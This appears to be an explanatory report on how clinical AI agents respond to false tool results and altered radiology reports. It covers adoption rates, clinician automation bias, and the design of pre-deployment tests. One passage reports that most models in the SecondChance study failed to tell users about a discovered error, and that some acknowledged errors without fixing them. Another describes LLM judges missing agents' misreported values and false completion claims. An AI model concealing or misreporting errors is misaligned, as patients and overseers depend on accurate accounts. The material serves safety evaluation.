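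These recovery rates are higher than the adoption rates in the 14-model study would suggest, largely because the agent could still find the correct information. Yang and colleagues planted the same wrong answer in the results of every search, while in this experiment every later call returned correct information. This experiment also began with questions that the agent had already answered correctly. It resembles a case where a patient has one false CT report and a correct ultrasound, while the 14-model study is closer to a case where the patient's only scan has a false report.

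Few models reliably tell the user about an error they discover. In *SecondChance*, Dokme, Avsian and Heck (2026) had 12 models take over a task just after an agent had made a mistake, such as turning on roaming for the wrong phone line. In simulated telecom and banking conversations, GPT-6.1-sol told the user about the mistake in 74% of runs without a repair plan. No other model did so in more than 6%, even when told that there was an error or where it was.

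With a repair plan, six models told the user about the error in more than 60% of runs, but some did not fix it. One of these, gpt-oss-20b, acknowledged the error in 61% of runs and never corrected it. Dokme and colleagues studied mistaken actions, not false tool results. A model judged whether the agent had acknowledged the error, and no human checked its judgments. The results still show that fixing an error and reporting it need separate scores.

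### What happens when the false result arrives

Some errors may be easier for a model to register than others. Xu, Pedersen and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness Analysis of Agentic AI to Inconsistent and Incomplete Tool Responses*, measured how surprising a returned text was to a small model, Qwen3-8B, in simulated retail customer service. For a text *x* of |*x*| tokens, the surprise per token is

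$$S_k(x)=-\frac{1}{|x|}\log P(x\mid c_k), \qquad G=S_1-S_0.$$

For *S*₀, the model sees only a description of the tool, and for *S*₁ it also sees the conversation so far. The conversation usually makes a correct result easier to predict, which makes *G* negative. If the result contradicts the conversation, *S*₁ should rise and bring *G* closer to zero. For example, if *S*₀ is 1.2 and *S*₁ is 0.5, *G* is −0.7. A contradiction that raises *S*₁ to 0.8 would change *G* to −0.4.

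The researchers replaced an order record with an error message, changed its payment identifier to one that did not belong to the customer, or changed the order's status. They also checked whether the model's most likely next action changed, but only in cases where the model was not already almost certain what to do.

| Alteration | More surprising given the tool description alone | *G* increased | Most likely next action changed |
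|---|---|---|---|
| Error message | 53 of 53 | 45 of 53 | 15 of 22 |
| Wrong payment identifier | 18 of 37 | 30 of 37 | 0 of 16 |
| Wrong order status | 25 of 46 | 26 of 46 | 6 of 20 |

The error message was the easiest to distinguish. The wrong payment identifier stood out only if the right one was already in the conversation. *G* rose in 30 of the 31 cases where it was, and in none of the six where it wasn't. The wrong status left no clear signal, because the model would have had to work out the contradiction from the customer's description or the shop's rules.

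The wrong status could still lead to a harmful action. It changed the most likely next action 15 times over the rest of the conversation. None of the new actions would have rechecked the order, and nine would have changed the customer's records. After an error message, 16 of 28 such changes were towards rechecking.

The study covers one model and one kind of task, and the researchers calculated the probability of each action without letting the agent act. Their "incomplete" result was an error message, which is much easier to notice than one sentence missing from a report.

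### Whether stronger models do better

Stronger models seem less likely to be misled by false tool results, but not in every setting. In the audit by Roy and colleagues, the more advanced models abandoned fewer correct answers after a false tool result. But Opus 5, the most advanced of the four, also tended to disregard correct results.

The 14-model study allows fairer comparisons because it includes five pairs of larger and smaller models from the same series. When the errors were plausible, the larger model had the lower adoption rate in 13 of 15 comparisons. The exceptions were gpt-oss-120b with the code executor and the reasoning version of Qwen3-235B with the sub-agent. Yang and colleagues also tested four more advanced models on 90 of the search questions: Grok 4.6, GPT-5.4, and Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5. These models did better than the 14-model average but still adopted 49%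 to 59% of the false answers, with override rates of 33% to 40%.

Wang and Vemuri found the reverse among small models. Agreement with their prediction tool rose from 60% for a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters to 98% for one with 7 billion. These figures include cases in which the tool was right, so higher agreement doesn't necessarily mean worse judgement, but it does suggest that a model may rely more on its tools as it gets better at using them.

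Extra reasoning also has mixed effects. With it, both sizes of Qwen3 adopted plausible errors less often with all three of Yang and colleagues' tools. But it did harm in a medical test, in which Feng, Lu and colleagues (2026, *Do LLMs Value the Right Evidence?*) gave nine models the facts of 1,050 cases one at a time and let them decide when to commit to a diagnosis. With reasoning turned on, seven models committed before they had enough evidence in 94% to nearly 100% of cases. Without it, the more capable models made fewer premature diagnoses but often waited too long.

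Feng and colleagues also added misleading evidence to 318 of the cases. Strong misleading evidence lowered final accuracy by up to 26.7 points more than weak misleading evidence. It shifted the models towards the wrong diagnosis even when they already had enough information to identify the right one. The evidence was part of the case description, not tool output, but the result suggests that a late false report could lead an agent to abandon a correct diagnosis.

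Newer models look much better at noticing contradictions in a question. Opus 4.8 rejected 7 of the 30 impossible mechanics problems, Opus 5 rejected 23, and Opus 5.5 and GPT-6-Astra rejected all 30. Skill at solving problems does not fully explain this, because GPT-5.5 solved fewer of the valid problems than Opus 4.8 (16 of 25 compared with 19) but rejected 28 of the impossible ones. In the Charité study of radiology records, the number of serious errors also differed greatly between agents.

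Many of these results are dated. The ICML study tested GPT-4.1 and Llama-3.3-70B, which are old, and GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.7 Flash, Sonnet 5 and Opus 5 have newer successors. Even Fable 5.1, GPT-6-Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol are no longer the latest versions. The experiments with these last three models also covered impossible questions, the agents' own mistakes and mostly obvious tool failures. Gupta found that GPT-6.1 Sol completed every recoverable task observed in one experiment, but an agent that can retry after an error message will not necessarily question a well-written false report.

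### What this suggests for altered findings

None of these experiments changed a body part, removed a finding from a report or made its wording vaguer, so what follows is inference. An agent is probably most likely to notice a body-part swap if the correct location already appears in the conversation, as the payment identifier did. If the request says "known right kidney mass", the word "left" in the report contradicts it. If the only clue is that an adrenal mass rarely causes blood in the urine, the agent has to infer the conflict, as it would have had to with the false order status. Models often caught a reversed sign in arithmetic because they could calculate the right one, but an agent cannot work out which kidney contains a mass without evidence about the patient.

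In one of the mathematics problems, an agent noticed an omission. Haiku 4.5 asked a tool to solve *x*² − 11*x* + 24 = 0 and received only the answer 8. It remarked that such equations typically have two solutions, and found the missing 3. An agent could likewise question a report that describes only one kidney, because nearly everyone has two. But it would have no expected number to check against if a report left out a small lung nodule.

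Hedged wording is the least tested alteration. Xu and colleagues predict that an ambiguous result would cause no extra surprise, because it contradicts nothing, but would spread the model's probabilities over more next actions. This wider spread could be the right response to a report of a "possible" kidney mass if the added actions include another scan. The agent would then need to tell the user that the mass is uncertain.

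## What reviewers catch and what to test before deployment

In experiments, clinicians who were given wrong advice caught some errors and missed many. How many they caught depended on their experience and probably also on how easily they could check the advice. A hospital that accepts occasional false findings from an agent because a clinician reads the diagnosis before anyone acts on it is therefore relying on a check that may miss many of them.

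### Clinicians who receive wrong advice

In the best-known experiment, reported in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale that helps doctors choose the next step in care. With each mammogram, they saw a suggested rating that supposedly came from an AI system. The first 10 suggestions were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

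| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (11) | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced (11) | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced (5) | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The very experienced group averaged more than 15 years of practice but still got fewer than half of the ratings right after a wrong suggestion, according to RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023). The figure is rough because the group had only five people. The radiologists had a suggestion for every mammogram, so the drop in accuracy combines the harm from wrong suggestions with any help from correct ones.

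*Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, cautions against applying these figures directly to practice, partly because the AI was simulated. The simulated AI also had a high error rate, 30% in the main set. Radiologists might stop trusting a real tool that failed so often, and they might be less watchful with one that rarely failed.

In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, a 2025 study, nine readers examined 20 brain scans both with and without AI markings. On scans where the AI marked an aneurysm that did not exist, inexperienced readers rated 63.3% as unremarkable without the markings and 23.3% with them. The share fell from 60.0% to 46.7% for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 63.3% for very experienced readers. Each figure comes from only 30 ratings, but the results suggest that experience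 can protect readers from false AI markings when they can see the scan.

A diagnostic agent gives its advice in writing, so a 2025 randomized trial is a closer comparison. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 physicians in Pakistan each diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, now an old model. All had completed 20 hours of training that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. For half of the physicians, the researchers inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

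Physicians given error-free recommendations chose the right diagnosis in 90.5% of cases, compared with 76.1% for those whose recommendations contained errors in three of the six cases. If both groups did equally well on the three unaltered cases, the gap on the other three was about 29 percentage points. Reading a wrong recommendation may have done even more harm, because only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician.

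An agent's advice can also correct a clinician. In *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026), five junior specialists made their own diagnoses before seeing the agent's. When their first diagnosis was wrong, they corrected it 35.4% to 47.2% of the time, but they sometimes replaced a correct diagnosis with the agent's wrong one.

Dratsch suggests showing users how confident the system is. That could help when the agent is unsure, but an agent that reads a clear but false CT report has good reason to be confident.

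### Reviewers who see only the text

The radiologists in the mammogram and aneurysm experiments could see the images, but a clinician who signs off an agent's diagnosis may see only the agent's summary and perhaps the CT report. If the report names the wrong kidney, the clinician has to open the scan or examine the patient to catch the error. People also defer more to automated advice when it is harder to check, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education.

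Reviewers also miss many errors that are visible in the text alone. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model–Assisted Radiology Report Quality Assurance*, examined 95,582 reports from a hospital in Kunming, China. Junior radiologists had drafted the reports and senior radiologists had reviewed them, but 4.6% still contained at least one error that a reader could identify without the scan, such as a wrong side or a conclusion that contradicted the findings.

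Three other radiologists then searched 300 of the faulty reports for errors. They found and correctly classified 45% to 67% of the errors, compared with 96% for the language model Qwen3. Some of the radiologists' misses may have been errors they noticed but put in the wrong category. But they knew they were looking for errors and spent about a minute on each report, so they may have been more careful than a busy clinician.

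Physicians may catch even fewer errors in text written by AI. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which physicians reviewing AI-drafted messages to patients caught roughly a quarter to a third of the planted omissions and about the same share of the planted factual errors.

Adding a reviewer helps most when the agent and the reviewer fail on different cases, as *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026) argues. Suppose an agent adopts 40 of 100 false findings and a clinician misses half of all false findings. If their mistakes are unrelated, about 20 errors will get past both. If the clinician misses the same plausible errors that fooled the agent, all 40 could get through. This is a real risk when both rely on the same false report.

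### Language models as reviewers

Hospitals and developers can also have a second language model, often called a judge, review an agent's work. In *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, Ghafouri (2026) tested this on tasks from *MedAgentBench*. He started with 193 correct runs, some by agents and some scripted, and made 416 copies with one error each. Six open models judged the correct and faulty runs separately.

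The table shows how often the judges caught each kind of error when they saw the agent's actions, its reasoning and the record system's responses. It also shows the results for a program with fixed rules.

| Error | What changed | Judges' average | Fixed rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong patient | A search or order used another patient's number | 98% | 100% |
| Wrong dose | The dose was ten times too high or too low | 93% | 100% |
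| Wrong unit | For example, mEq became mg | 99% | 30% |
| Ignored result | The order, or lack of one, conflicted with a laboratory value | 78% | 100% |
| Skipped check | The agent never looked up a required laboratory value | 95% | 100% |
| Misreported value | The agent's account contradicted the record | 49% | 70% |
| False completion | The agent reported an order that it never placed | 80% | 100% |
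| Wrong code | The order named another test, drug or referral | 95% | 0% |

The main measure is the share of faulty runs that a judge flags minus the share of correct runs that it flags, because a judge could otherwise get a high score by calling every run unsafe. Judges who saw the full log averaged 0.75 on this measure and flagged about 6% of the correct runs. When they saw only the task and the final answer, they flagged 56% of the correct runs and could not tell them from the faulty ones.

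Ghafouri also made 60 harmless edits, such as reordering the fields in a request or adding a zero to the end of a decimal. These barely changed the verdicts, so the judges were probably reacting to the clinical errors rather than to signs of editing.

The judges did worst on misreported values, the error closest to an altered finding. Showing them the agent's reasoning made this worse, reducing the difference between faulty and correct runs by 0.18. Ghafouri reviewed 40 explanations from judges that had called a faulty run safe, and nine mentioned that the value contradicted the record. Medical training did not help either. MedGemma, a medical version of Gemma, missed four of nine tenfold overdoses, while the other five judges caught all nine.

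Using all six judges together helped only slightly, raising the difference from 0.81 for the best single judge to about 0.85, because the judges tended to miss the same errors. Combining a majority vote of the judges with the fixed rules worked better and caught 97% of the errors. The judges caught nearly all of the wrong codes, which the rules missed entirely.

These results are probably too optimistic for altered findings, because the record system in Ghafouri's experiment returned correct responses. The judge could therefore compare a misreported value with the correct one. When an agent faithfully copies a false CT report, nothing in the log contradicts it.

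Judges have difficulty detecting omissions even when they have a complete source. Fox and colleagues gave judges the transcript of a consultation and a clinical note about it in which one fact had been removed, added or changed. They measured how often a judge scored the faulty note below the correct version, where guessing would give 50%. Across eight simple designs, judges did so 79% to 94% of the time for added or changed facts and 50% to 63% of the time for omissions.

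The judges improved when they first listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note. One version of this method flagged 36.9% of the notes with omissions and 6.2% of the correct notes. A more elaborate version flagged 24.6% and 2.7%. A CT report has no transcript, so the list would have to come from a report template.

### How many errors to expect

The number of patients affected depends on how often findings are wrong. Wrong-side errors are common. In *Revealing the most common reporting errors through data mining*, the words that senior radiologists changed most often in residents' draft reports were "one", "none", "right" and "left".

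Estimates of wrong-side errors in finished reports vary widely. A study at Massachusetts General Hospital found 88 such errors in more than a million reports and rated 80% of them clinically important (Shapiro, 2009, *Side Discrepancy Errors in Radiology Reports Rare But Often Clinically Significant*). The researchers searched for corrections that radiologists had added to their reports, so they missed errors that nobody had noticed (Health Imaging, *Radiologists infrequently misidentify body side of lesion*). The lead author thought such counts might be too low "by a factor of 20 or more" (Medical Xpress, 2009, *Side discrepancy errors in radiology reports rare but often clinically significant*).

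Weng, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Laterality Errors in Combined Radiographic Studies*, checked the reports themselves and found a much higher rate. Of 10,000 X-ray reports from three branches of a Taiwanese hospital, 1.2% contained a wrong-side error. All the orders named a side, as they would for a knee or a shoulder, so the rate for all reports is probably lower.

Reports filed under the wrong patient seem to be rarer. A search of 1.7 million examinations at two US centres found about 4 such errors per 100,000, according to 2 Minute Medicine's *Significant number of wrong patient errors in radiology reports*. That search also relied on reports that mentioned the error.

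To estimate the number of false findings that an agent will adopt, multiply the number of studies by the share with a false finding (*b*) and by the agent's adoption rate (*a*):

$$\text{expected errors per 1,000 studies}=1{,}000\times b\times a.$$

The table is an illustration, not a forecast. It uses the lowest and highest commission-error rates that Roy and colleagues found after a false tool result, 7.7% and 83.3%. Those rates are for negated findings, so rates for wrong-side errors could be quite different.

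| Wrong-side errors per 1,000 reports | Adopted at 7.7% | Adopted at 83.3% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.08 (Massachusetts count) | 0.006 | 0.07 |
| 1.7 (the same count multiplied by 20) | 0.13 | 1.4 |
| 12 (Taiwanese X-rays) | 0.9 | 10 |

If a clinician catches a third of the errors that the agent adopts, every figure falls by a third. The uncertainty about how often reports are wrong is far larger, so a hospital should audit a sample of its own reports before relying on such an estimate.

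An agent can rarely detect a missing finding from the report alone, so the base rate matters most for this type of error. In *A Multimodal AI Assistant for Longitudinal Chest X-Ray Reporting* (2025), radiologists compared reports with the X-rays and found that 0.8% of those written by radiologists had more than one omission. This figure excludes reports with a single omission, although some omissions would not affect treatment.

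Because errors are rare, false alarms are also a bigger problem. If 1% of runs contained an error, only 25% of the warnings from Ghafouri's strongest judge would be correct, which is about three false alarms for every correct warning. If 5% did, 63% would be correct.

Weng and colleagues saw this effect when they used GPT-4o, now an old model, to look for wrong-side errors. On an artificial set with similar numbers of faulty and correct reports, 97.9% of its warnings were correct. On real reports from another branch, it still caught 89% of the errors, but only 21.9% of its warnings were correct. A test in which half the reports are faulty can therefore make a safeguard look much more practical than it is.

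### How many cases to test

Suppose an agent handles 300 altered reports without adopting a single false finding. Its true adoption rate could still be above zero. If the rate is *p* and the cases are independent, the probability of no failures in 300 cases is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. The 95% upper limit is the value of *p* that makes this probability 5%:

$$(1-p)^{300}=0.05,\qquad p=1-0.05^{1/300}\approx 1.0\%.$$

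If reports contain 12 wrong-side errors per 1,000, an agent that adopted 1% of them would adopt 0.12 per 1,000 reports, or about one in every 8,300. A single failure in the 300 cases would raise the upper limit on the adoption rate to about 1.6%, and the tester would need about 475 cases in total, with no second failure, to bring it back to 1%. Smaller tests leave much more uncertainty. In the audit by Roy and colleagues, Opus 5 adopted 1 of 13 false tool results, which is compatible with a true rate of more than 30%.

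The limit applies only to the alteration and setting tested. An agent that passes with left-right swaps in CT reports could still fail when findings are missing, or when the same swaps appear in X-ray reports. To get a 1% limit for each of the three alterations in both kinds of report, a tester would need six sets of 300 cases, or 1,800 in total.

The cases also have to be independent. Ten runs on each of 30 patients do not count as 300 cases, because an agent that misses an error once will often miss it again. Repeated runs show how consistent the agent is, but the tester should calculate uncertainty from the number of patients.

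Many current agents would probably fail long before the 300th case. The test would then estimate the adoption rate. For example, 90 failures in 300 cases would give a rate of 30%, give or take about 5 points.

### What the test set should contain

The hospital's own reports are a good source of test cases because the agent will have to handle their style and usual gaps. Each case needs at least three versions: the original, one with a single altered finding, and one with a harmless edit. The original and the harmlessly edited version show how often the agent raises a false alarm.

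Removing a finding from a clinical note takes care because the note may state it more than once. In the notes that Fox and colleagues edited, 32% of the facts appeared in more than one place. When they tried to remove every trace of a fact, 44% of the attempts failed a later check, mostly because the fact was still there or the note no longer read naturally.

Clinicians should also grade the clinical significance of the planted errors before the test. In *RadMatch* (2026), a method for evaluating radiology reports, every inserted error was meant to be clinically significant, but radiologists judged 71% of the invented findings insignificant.

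A fair test requires errors that the agent could detect, but the test set should also include some that it could not, scored separately. These show the hospital how many errors its other safeguards will have to catch.

The test should use the same system the hospital plans to use, including its instructions, tools, turn limit, any software that summarizes earlier results, and safeguards such as MedGuard or the Charité checks. Running the same cases without the safeguards will show how much they help and how many correct entries they block. A new model or a changed report format can alter the results, so either is a reason to repeat the test.

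If the hospital relies on clinicians to catch the AI's errors, the test should include those clinicians. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* notes that guidance for clinical AI consistently calls for human oversight but rarely explains where to place it or how to tell whether it works. *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis*, a review, recommends recording the clinician's first decision, the AI's result and the clinician's final decision. The hospital can then count how often the AI corrects a clinician and how often it turns a correct decision into a wrong one.

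In the kidney case, the clinician would first examine the patient and record pain on the right, then read the agent's diagnosis of a mass in the left kidney. The tester would note whether the clinician opens the scan, asks the radiologist, or signs off on the diagnosis. Clinicians should know that the test includes errors but not which cases contain them, and most cases should be correct, as in ordinary practice.
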